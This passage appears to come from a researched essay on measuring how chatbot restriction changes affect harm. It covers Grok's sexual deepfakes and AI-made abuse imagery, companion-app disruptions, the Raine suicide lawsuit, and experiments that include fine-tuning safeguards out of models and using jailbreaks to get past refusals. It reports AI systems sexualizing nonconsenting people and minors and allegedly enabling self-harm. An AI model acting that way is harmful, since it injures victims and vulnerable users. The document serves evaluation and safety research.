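| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
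| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. The growth could be as much as ninefold, because the 2024 total may include some or all of the roughly 31,000 reports of all kinds that Amazon's AI division filed that year. Either way, the growth is far less than the 22-fold rise in the headline figures. It could also reflect better detection, or companies ticking the box more often.

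Changes in reporting rules alone can greatly increase the number of reports. After a 2024 law required platforms to report child sex trafficking, reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC interprets the increase as a more realistic view of existing crime.

Grok's photo editing can't explain the 2025 figures, because it was available for only the last three days of the year. The 2026 figures will cover the episode but may be hard to interpret. More than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offense occurred, and NCMEC says the company's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. If better reporting also means more reports, xAI's count could rise even as abuse falls.

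Other NCMEC data come closer to measuring harm. The organization has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Its staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies flagged only about 11,000. Staff labels depend less on companies' reporting habits than the checkbox does. If NCMEC published monthly counts of these labels for each tool involved, researchers could look for a jump in January 2026.

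Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse images online, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The finding doesn't show how much of this material the app produced. Counts of public posts on X miss any images made in the app and not posted there.

### xAI's response

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned at the start of January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This warning put the responsibility on users. Within two weeks, X limited the tool itself and said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

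The limits partly worked. Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikini images, though it still produced images of women in somewhat less revealing outfits. Reuters later found that Grok still sexualized people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok's website. xAI said it had introduced new safeguards. The companies did not answer questions about the images but soon removed them.

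### What regulators have found so far

The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By October 14, Ofcom had gathered enough evidence to begin deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it has not published a decision. It also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X, which X has fixed. Ofcom says this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

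The investigation also can't cover everything Grok produced. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't apply to the standalone Grok service for this kind of image. If users moved from X to the app after January, neither Ofcom's investigation nor the researchers' samples would include the images they made there.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The investigation had not concluded as of December 3. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week of December 3. Researchers can study this as another change with a known date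 if they collect baseline figures from the weeks before it.

A ruling against X would establish that the company broke its legal duties, but not how many people its product harmed. The investigations could still improve the measurements, because Ofcom has sent X legally binding demands for information. Those demands could cover data that outside researchers lack, such as daily counts of requests and refusals from before December 29. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the EU law in late 2025, but X refused.

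## Judging changes to intimacy and self-harm rules in chatbots

When a chatbot plays a romantic partner or answers someone who is suicidal, the person most at risk is usually the user, whereas many of the people in Grok's edited photos had never used Grok. Outside researchers rarely see these private conversations, so most study what users post on forums such as Reddit. They also have few loosenings to study, because nearly all the changes with a known date are tightenings and the most widely announced loosening, ChatGPT's adult mode, never launched.

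### What a tightening can show about a loosening

If users become more distressed when a company bans intimate conversations, it is tempting to conclude that allowing them would make people less distressed. That follows only if someone who has lost a companion feels the same as someone who never had one. Here are two invented cases, with distress scored out of 100:

| | Never had a companion | Has one | Lost one |
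|---|---|---|---|
| Companions help | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| Companions harm | 30 | 35 | 45 |

In the first case, loosening the rules lowers distress by 5 points for a new user, and tightening them later raises it by 15. In the second, loosening raises distress by 5 points and tightening raises it by another 10. Tightening raises distress in both cases, so we can't tell from that rise whether the companion was good for people.

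Tightening a restriction can still show how attached users had become to a feature and what harm removing it does. That harm matters to a company considering loosening a restriction, because it may have to reverse the change later.

In a randomized trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group spent more time with other people and became slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and participants had agreed to stop and knew they would get it back. Their situation was very different from that of someone who loses a chatbot romantic partner without warning.

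### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and paying subscribers could once engage in sexual role-play with theirs. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide without telling users first. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

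In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used a program to label each post as positive, negative or neutral, and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems. The shares of negative posts below come from dividing their daily averages.

| | January 1 – February 2 | February 3–28 |
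|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative share of posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The number of negative posts per day rose sixfold, but their share of all posts rose by only about half. Much of the increase came from the forums getting busier. Some of the new posts probably came from people who rarely posted until they had something to complain about. The analysis doesn't account for this because it compares posts from before and after rather than following the same people. Including only users who posted in both periods would remove that problem.

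De Freitas and colleagues ruled out a seasonal pattern. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around February 3 in 2023 but fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. A later Replika update, in June 2023, brought no such rise. However, neither comparison separates the effect of losing the feature from the effect of the news about Italy's order, which came out on the date the researchers used for the removal. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times that February.

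The researchers also checked the labels by hand. Of 100 posts that the program had labeled sad, 65 explicitly mentioned sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. Of another 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 of those blamed the changes. Many users were therefore upset about their companions, but a program's label often overstates what someone wrote. Posts labeled joyful also increased, partly because people were being ironic.

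It is unclear how long the reaction lasted, because the data end on February 28 and the negative share was still above its old level on nearly every day until then. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, says the effect persisted for close to a month, but that is the shortest it could have lasted.

The posts came from 3,784 people, or roughly one in 660 of the approximately 2.5 million active users Replika had at the time, according to the researchers. People who post about an app are likely to be more attached to it than people who don't, and surveys posted in different Replika communities can reach very different groups. In one survey, 101 users with an average age of 31 said they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In another, 120 participants with an average age of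 about 52 expected to mourn their Replika more than a favorite app or car, but less than a pet.

### The restoration that nobody measured

On March 24, 2023, Replika let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the old version of their companion, including erotic role-play. This loosened a restriction on a known date for some users but not others. I have found no study that measured its effects. De Freitas and colleagues' posts end more than three weeks before the restoration, except those used in their comparison with the June update. That comparison reports how much negativity changed around the update, not whether it had returned to its January level.

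An experiment on restoring a companion asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. The researchers randomly varied whether the companion turned cold and whether the company let users go back to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

| | Companion unchanged | Companion turns cold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way back | 8.5 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
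| Old version available | 16.2 | 39.0 | 22.8 |

Being able to undo the cold update roughly halved its effect. Randomization makes this the strongest design in the paper, but participants were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary event, which people often do badly. The imagined companion had also become cold in general, which is a bigger change than refusing sexual role-play.

A further experiment described updates that made a companion more capable. Imagined mourning averaged 14 points with no change, 21 when the companion understood language better, and 40 when it could talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. Adding an ability, as a loosening might, can therefore upset existing users too if they feel that it changes the relationship.

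Replika's sign-up cutoff could have supported a much better study. Users who joined in the last days of January had erotic role-play for about a week at most before losing it, and could get it back in March. Those who joined in the first days of February had it for a day or two, if at all, and could not get it back. Neither group had much time to grow attached, so comparing their loneliness that summer would come close to measuring the effect of having the feature rather than never having had it, which is the effect a loosening study needs.

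The study would have needed sign-up dates from the company and a survey of both groups. It would also have had to account for the February 3 news, which may have changed who signed up. Only some eligible users would have switched back, so the estimate would have needed the fuzzy cutoff formula. Few people join an app in any one week, and fewer pay for it, so the study could probably have detected only a large effect.

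### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, which many people found warmer. De Freitas and three colleagues studied this change and the Replika update in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the updates.

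The negative share rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. For Replika, the later figure matches the earlier paper's, but the starting figure is about half the earlier paper's. The measured increase is therefore nearly twice as large, 25 points instead of the earlier paper's 13, probably because the 2026 paper selected or labeled posts differently.

About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health, compared with 15% of such posts about ChatGPT. These percentages cover only posts by people who were already grieving, so they don't show how many users' mental health got worse. De Freitas told Boles that the research captures only language, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are likely to react more strongly than the average user. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review,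 concludes that the available evidence doesn't establish dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

The ChatGPT change is also a poor test of output restrictions. Users lost a whole model, with its tone and habits, and these results don't separate the effects of that loss from those of any change in what ChatGPT would refuse. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest movement. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, even though everyone in the sample had joined a campaign to save it. The study concluded that users protested mainly because they were forced to switch.

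OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, so the 30 days after the update include both the loss and, for some users, the return. If the return calmed people, the 13-point rise understates the effect of the loss. The Guardian reported that OpenAI then retired GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. Comparing the two removals could show whether notice helps, though by February the most attached users may have been those who had already paid to keep the model.

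### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

It is useful to study several updates together because a single update can coincide with many other things. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions from February 2023 to May 2026 when a company changed or ended something people used for companionship. Only some of these were changes to what the model would say.

| What changed | Events | Example |
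|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | The Soulmate app shut down |
| Less time, fewer messages or less history | 7 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors |
| Narrower range of permitted conversation | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic content for teenagers |
| New underlying model | 4 | An update made GPT-4o flatter users too much |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play |
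| One way of reaching the service disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's app store |

The clearest output restrictions are the five narrowings and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Character.AI's ban on minors, an account rule, belongs with them. The company, which makes chatbots that play characters, came under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. Do and colleagues attribute 15 of the 30 events at least partly to safety or regulation.

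The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the item on the list closest to a loosening. It made the model excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit activity for an interrupted time series. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Programs trained on mental health forums labeled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The statistical model also included forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in how people wrote.

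These are the immediate changes after an average event. The researchers report them on a logarithmic scale, converted here to percentages:

| Sign in posts | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose by 0.23 standard deviations (interval about −0.13 to 0.58). Loneliness and depression showed no clear average change. Two of these intervals include zero, but Do and colleagues kept those results because their method limits how often an effect's direction is wrong.

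The changes are small in absolute terms. If 20 in every 1,000 posts showed suicidal expression before an event (an invented figure), about 22 would afterwards. Across a large forum, that increase could still mean many people in distress.

The two-week window limits what the study can show about how long the increases lasted. Stress fell back by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the initial rise would take about 15 days to disappear, one day longer than the window. The rate is uncertain, and its interval includes zero. The other average increases showed no clear decline in that time.

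The kind of disruption mattered more. Do and colleagues classed an event as a break in the relationship if users lost something that had sustained it, such as a model, a memory or a form of intimacy. This group included all five narrowings and the Replika removal. The change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher for these events than for the rest (interval 10% to 91%). The odds of loneliness were 49% higher (7% to 108%) when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

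Breaks in the relationship made up 22 of the 30 events. If the mix was similar among the 19 analyzed events, the model for the first comparison implies that suicidal expression rose by about 23% after such a break and fell by about 15% after a milder change, such as an unpopular new model. The fall probably occurred because users posted many more complaints about the product, which made distressed posts a smaller share of the total. It seems unlikely that the milder changes made users less suicidal. An increase in complaints could also hide part of the harm after a serious break.

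Two other features of the study probably push the estimates up. Unless users lost access to a companion completely, the study included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction. The average therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded.

The labels may also be less reliable than they seem. The programs were about 90% accurate in earlier tests. If 2% of posts were suicidal and a program judged both suicidal and non-suicidal posts correctly 90% of the time, it would flag 11.6% of posts, and 84% of those flags would be false. After a disruption, people write about loss, endings and not being able to go on without someone, and this language is likely to trigger false flags.

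The results also don't isolate the effect of output restrictions. Do and colleagues report averages across all 19 events, which combine safety rules with events unrelated to safety. They also report differences by risk factor, but no separate estimate for the events that narrowed what chatbots could say.

There is also no separate estimate for Character.AI's ban, which would be hard to study on Reddit because users' ages rarely appear there. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people who lose companions through updates, safety measures or shutdowns report grief comparable to losing a person. Such accounts help explain what the loss is like for the people who describe it, but they can't show how the ban affected teenagers who never posted, some of whom may have been better off.

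### Starting with a companion

Yuan and colleagues studied what happens when people start using companion chatbots, which is closer to what a loosening would cause. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), they used matching and difference-in-differences to compare Reddit users who took up a companion chatbot with similar users who didn't. Language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among the companion users. In interviews, though, users also said the chatbots made them feel understood and let them practice social situations.

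This design compares having a companion with not having one, so the effects of losing one don't distort the result. Its main weakness is the user effect, because people may turn to a companion after a breakup, a death or a worsening depression that doesn't yet show in their posts. Their distress would then have increased anyway, and matching them on earlier posts can't correct for that. Joining a community of companion users could also make people more willing to write about feelings they already had. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

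The study also compares having a companion chatbot with not having one, while loosening the rules would usually change what an existing companion will do. A better test would follow people who sign up for the same app just before and just after it changes its intimacy rules.

### The Raine family's allegation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint in October to allege that the company had relaxed its rules on self-harm twice before his death to keep users engaged. Part of their claim that looser rules caused harm can be checked against the published rules.

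| Date of the rules | What they told the model to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Make a user in distress feel heard, point them to support, and not try to change the subject or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Never encourage or enable self-harm; respond with empathy, offer resources and encourage professional help |

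The rules changed in the direction the family describes. A model following the 2024 text continues the conversation where one following the 2022 text might have refused. The February 2025 text also listed self-harm under risky situations that need extra care, instead of under disallowed content. But it explicitly prohibited giving instructions or information that could enable self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam such help, as his parents allege, it broke that rule.

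Engagement was not the only reason for the change. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, and someone who keeps talking may eventually accept help. The wording of the rules doesn't show whether the new approach helps more people than it harms.

The wording of the rules also can't show that ChatGPT's answers changed on those dates. OpenAI could test this by sending the same self-harm conversations to archived versions of its models from before and after each change, and having clinicians grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The test should include long conversations, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on. A failure caused by a conversation's length could also have happened under the old rules.

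The family also points to how Adam's use changed. According to the amended complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, with 1.6% containing self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, with 17%. The February rule change came in between. But a deepening crisis or growing reliance on the chatbot would produce the same pattern under any rules. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, after the first rule change, so his use before and after that change can't be compared.

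OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around the safeguards and violated the terms of use, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint and the answer are each side's account, not a court's findings.

### One death and a million conversations

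The records of a single case can show how harm might happen. Investigators can read what the user asked, what the model replied and what the user did next. If a chatbot discourages a teenager from confiding in a parent, the record establishes that this failure is possible and shows where a safeguard should have worked, so developers can test for it. If the teenager later dies, proving that the reply caused the death is harder, because it requires a judgment about what the teenager would have done without that reply.

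A single case can't show how often similar conversations end in death, because nobody has counted the people who had them and survived, including any the chatbot helped. The public also hears about cases mainly when they end badly and a family sues. If a looser rule led to ten more deaths and prevented twenty others, the news would cover some of the ten, but hardly anyone would know about the twenty it prevented.

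OpenAI has published figures that suggest how many people are at risk. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to:

**0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week**

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures come from its own detection methods, and it cautioned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to measure. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, since many people with suicidal thoughts use ChatGPT, just as many use search engines.

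If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same suicide rate as the United States, about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 2,150 of them would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. We should therefore expect some of them to have discussed suicide with the chatbot, and the number of such cases can't establish whether a rule change added to the deaths. Detecting even a 10% increase would take millions of people, as the earlier power calculations showed.

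OpenAI also reported that, on a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's desired behavior 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure outputs. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a sound estimate of how many get a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and a reply that falls short of its standard may do no harm.

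A weekly series would be more useful than a single figure. OpenAI could publish the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent and the share of replies that clinicians judge harmful, using the same detection method before and after each rule change. The share of harmful replies matters more, since the share of users showing signs of suicidal intent could rise just because people had started to trust the chatbot with thoughts they used to keep to themselves.

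## Reading experiments that give people a less restricted model

The studies of Replika and Grok relied on natural experiments. When researchers run their own experiment, they decide who gets which model. What the result means still depends on what the comparison group gets, and few experiments have compared a less restricted model with a more restricted version of the same model.

### Less restricted than what?

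Suppose researchers set people a task that chatbots are supposed to refuse to help with, and split them into three groups. These figures are invented:

| Group | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and a restricted model | 18% |
| Internet and a loosened model | 20% |

**effect of having the loosened model = 20 − 10 = 10 points**

**effect of loosening the model = 20 − 18 = 2 points**

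Only a comparison with the restricted model measures the effect of the restriction. People with the restricted model did almost as well as people with the less restricted one, perhaps because it helped with the parts of the task that sounded harmless. Without this middle group, the trial would show only the 10-point difference, and readers might attribute all of it to the missing restrictions.

The 10 points that the whole model adds are an upper limit on the effect of loosening it only if the restricted model is at least as useful as the internet alone. If using the restricted model led some people to give up on the task, so that only 6% of its users finished, loosening it would add 14 points.

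Comparing people who have a model with people who have none is still the right design for some decisions, such as whether to release a new kind of model. For an open-weight model, what people can already download also matters, because it determines the marginal effect of the release.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the restriction itself. They recruited American adults online and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. Each then had a text conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory. The conversation typically lasted five or six minutes, after which participants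 rated their belief again.

The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove virtually all its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. Both versions received the same instructions, including permission to invent evidence.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Conversations in which the model argued for the theory when told to | 97% | 97% |
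| Rise in belief after arguments for the theory (95% interval) | 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) | 11.9 points (10.3 to 13.4) |
| Fall in belief after arguments against it (95% interval) | 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) | 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) |
| Share of claims for the theory that were false | 26.5% | 22.8% |

The version without safeguards raised belief by 1.7 points more than the standard one (95% interval −0.4 to 3.9), a difference that could be due to chance.

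GPT-4o had no working restriction on this kind of request for FAR.AI to remove, so both versions complied at the same rate. The comparison therefore can't show whether safeguards affect persuasion. It does test whether the fine-tuning made the model more persuasive in some other way, and any such increase was probably no more than about 4 points.

Even that estimate assumes that the two groups of participants were alike. Costello and colleagues randomized which side the chatbot took, but they recruited a separate sample for each version and compared the versions afterwards. They could have made a more reliable comparison with the same number of people by also randomizing the version within one large study.

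The experiment also lacked a group that didn't discuss the theory. Randomization therefore directly supports only the gap of about 26 points between people who heard arguments for the theory and people who heard arguments against it, both from the version without safeguards. Splitting that gap into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. This seems safe, because similar earlier experiments found almost no change in belief among people who talked to the chatbot about something else.

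### A restriction that did change beliefs

In the fourth study, 1,272 people were each randomly paired with one of four newer models at its default safety settings. This table covers those whose model had instructions to argue for the theory:

| Model | Share of conversations in which it did so | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points |
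| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, so people who talked to it ended up less convinced than when they started. The other three models raised belief by 20 points on average, a result 34 points higher than GPT-5.2's. Comparing those three models with a group that had no conversation would have shown a difference of only 20 points.

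The researchers assigned models at random, so differences between participants can't easily explain this gap in belief. Differences between the models might, since they come from four companies and vary in much more than their restrictions. But the gap in compliance is so large that it probably explains most of the gap in belief. Testing a version of GPT-5.2 with its refusals removed would settle whether it does.

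The third study tested a much simpler restriction, a hidden instruction telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among its 818 participants, arguments for the theory raised belief by just 4.6 points (95% interval 2.5 to 6.6). In 14.8% of those conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The rise in the remaining conversations must have been about:

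**(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points**

The standard version had raised belief by 11.9 points without the instruction. Of the 7-point reduction, roughly 4 points came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model wouldn't make the case. A researcher who only counted refusals would therefore have missed more than half of the restriction's effect. (This study again used a separate sample, and the researchers label its results exploratory.)

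The instruction did not stop the model from misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best-known trial of AI help with dangerous biology compared people who had a model with people who did not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except safety training. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of its kind.

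The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety filters but were still trained to refuse some requests. No participants used the same models with the filters on, so the trial can't show what the filters prevent.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
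|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among the 128 who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with models as without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

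The models may still have helped a little. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance across all participants (*p* = 0.059), but was significant among those who attended regularly (*p* = 0.025). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues call this a modest benefit, which seems fair, though they hadn't originally planned the pooled analysis.

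Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over time, those with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis that complicates this. Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing materials at a computer. In the original data, 56 people with models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29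 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task, compared with 21% of the original 56.

Mistaken advice from the models seems to explain some of the failures. The 41% may overstate how easy the manual part was, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

### Novices at a computer

Models of the same generation helped much more with biology tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background switched between using models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under just one of these conditions.

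Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The exception was a long virology exercise, in which people with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone had received the key research paper for that exercise, which may have left little for the models to add.

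The models kept their normal safeguards, yet 89.6% of the participants with access gave no indication of difficulty getting around them. This is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, since people may not mention every obstacle. But if the safeguards rarely hindered participants, removing them would have added little to these scores.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial's and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both trials used mid-2025 models, so better models can't explain the difference. One trial had filters off and the other left safeguards on, but the participants, tasks and scoring also differed, so the difference between the results doesn't measure the effect of safeguards.

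### Retraining an open-weight model to do its worst

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI compared a restricted model with loosened versions of it. Like the British fraud evaluation, the study had no human participants. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could make it.

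The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost nothing, which did little damage to its general abilities. They also trained some versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and others to be as capable as possible in hacking.

On one set of questions about planning biological attacks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it scored above the expert level of about 20%. Some of that rise came from added ability and some from fewer refusals.

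The same retrained gpt-oss model did not outperform three existing open-weight models on those questions by a statistically significant margin. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the other models' refusals. Comparing gpt-oss before and after retraining would therefore show a large effect, even though the retrained model would have given little extra help to an attacker who already had one of the others.

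Refusals made no difference in the hacking tests, because the original model never refused. Training slightly improved its scores on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. None of the models succeeded on simulated networks without hints.

Across the biology tests, retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than the existing open-weight models and mostly worse than OpenAI's o3. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the retrained model stayed below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

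OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. However, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, and this flaw in the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The study doesn't address whether any of the scores predict what a person could do with the model.

### The comparison that is still missing

| Study | Randomly assigned | Comparison | Outcome |
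|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first two studies | Whether the chatbot argued for or against a theory | GPT-4o without safeguards and standard GPT-4o, in separate samples | Belief just after the conversation |
| Costello and colleagues, fourth study | The side argued and the model | Four companies' models at default settings | Belief, and willingness to post about the theory |
| Hong and colleagues | Access to models with filters off | Internet only | Laboratory tasks completed |
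| Zhang and colleagues | Access to models with safeguards on, for 47 of the 57 people | Internet only | Accuracy on computer-based tasks |
| Wallace and colleagues | Nothing, as nobody took part | The same model before and after retraining, and other models | Test scores |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without its restrictions. Such a trial would also need an internet-only group, to show whether the restricted model helps or hinders people compared with the internet alone. The restricted version would also have to refuse some of what participants need, which the standard GPT-4o did not do.

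For persuasion, such a trial would be fairly easy, since the first two conspiracy studies already recruited 1,906 people online. Laboratory work is much harder to study. Suppose 6% of people complete the core tasks with a restricted model and 12% with a loosened one. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm as before, the trial would need about:

**people per group = 7.85 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 350**

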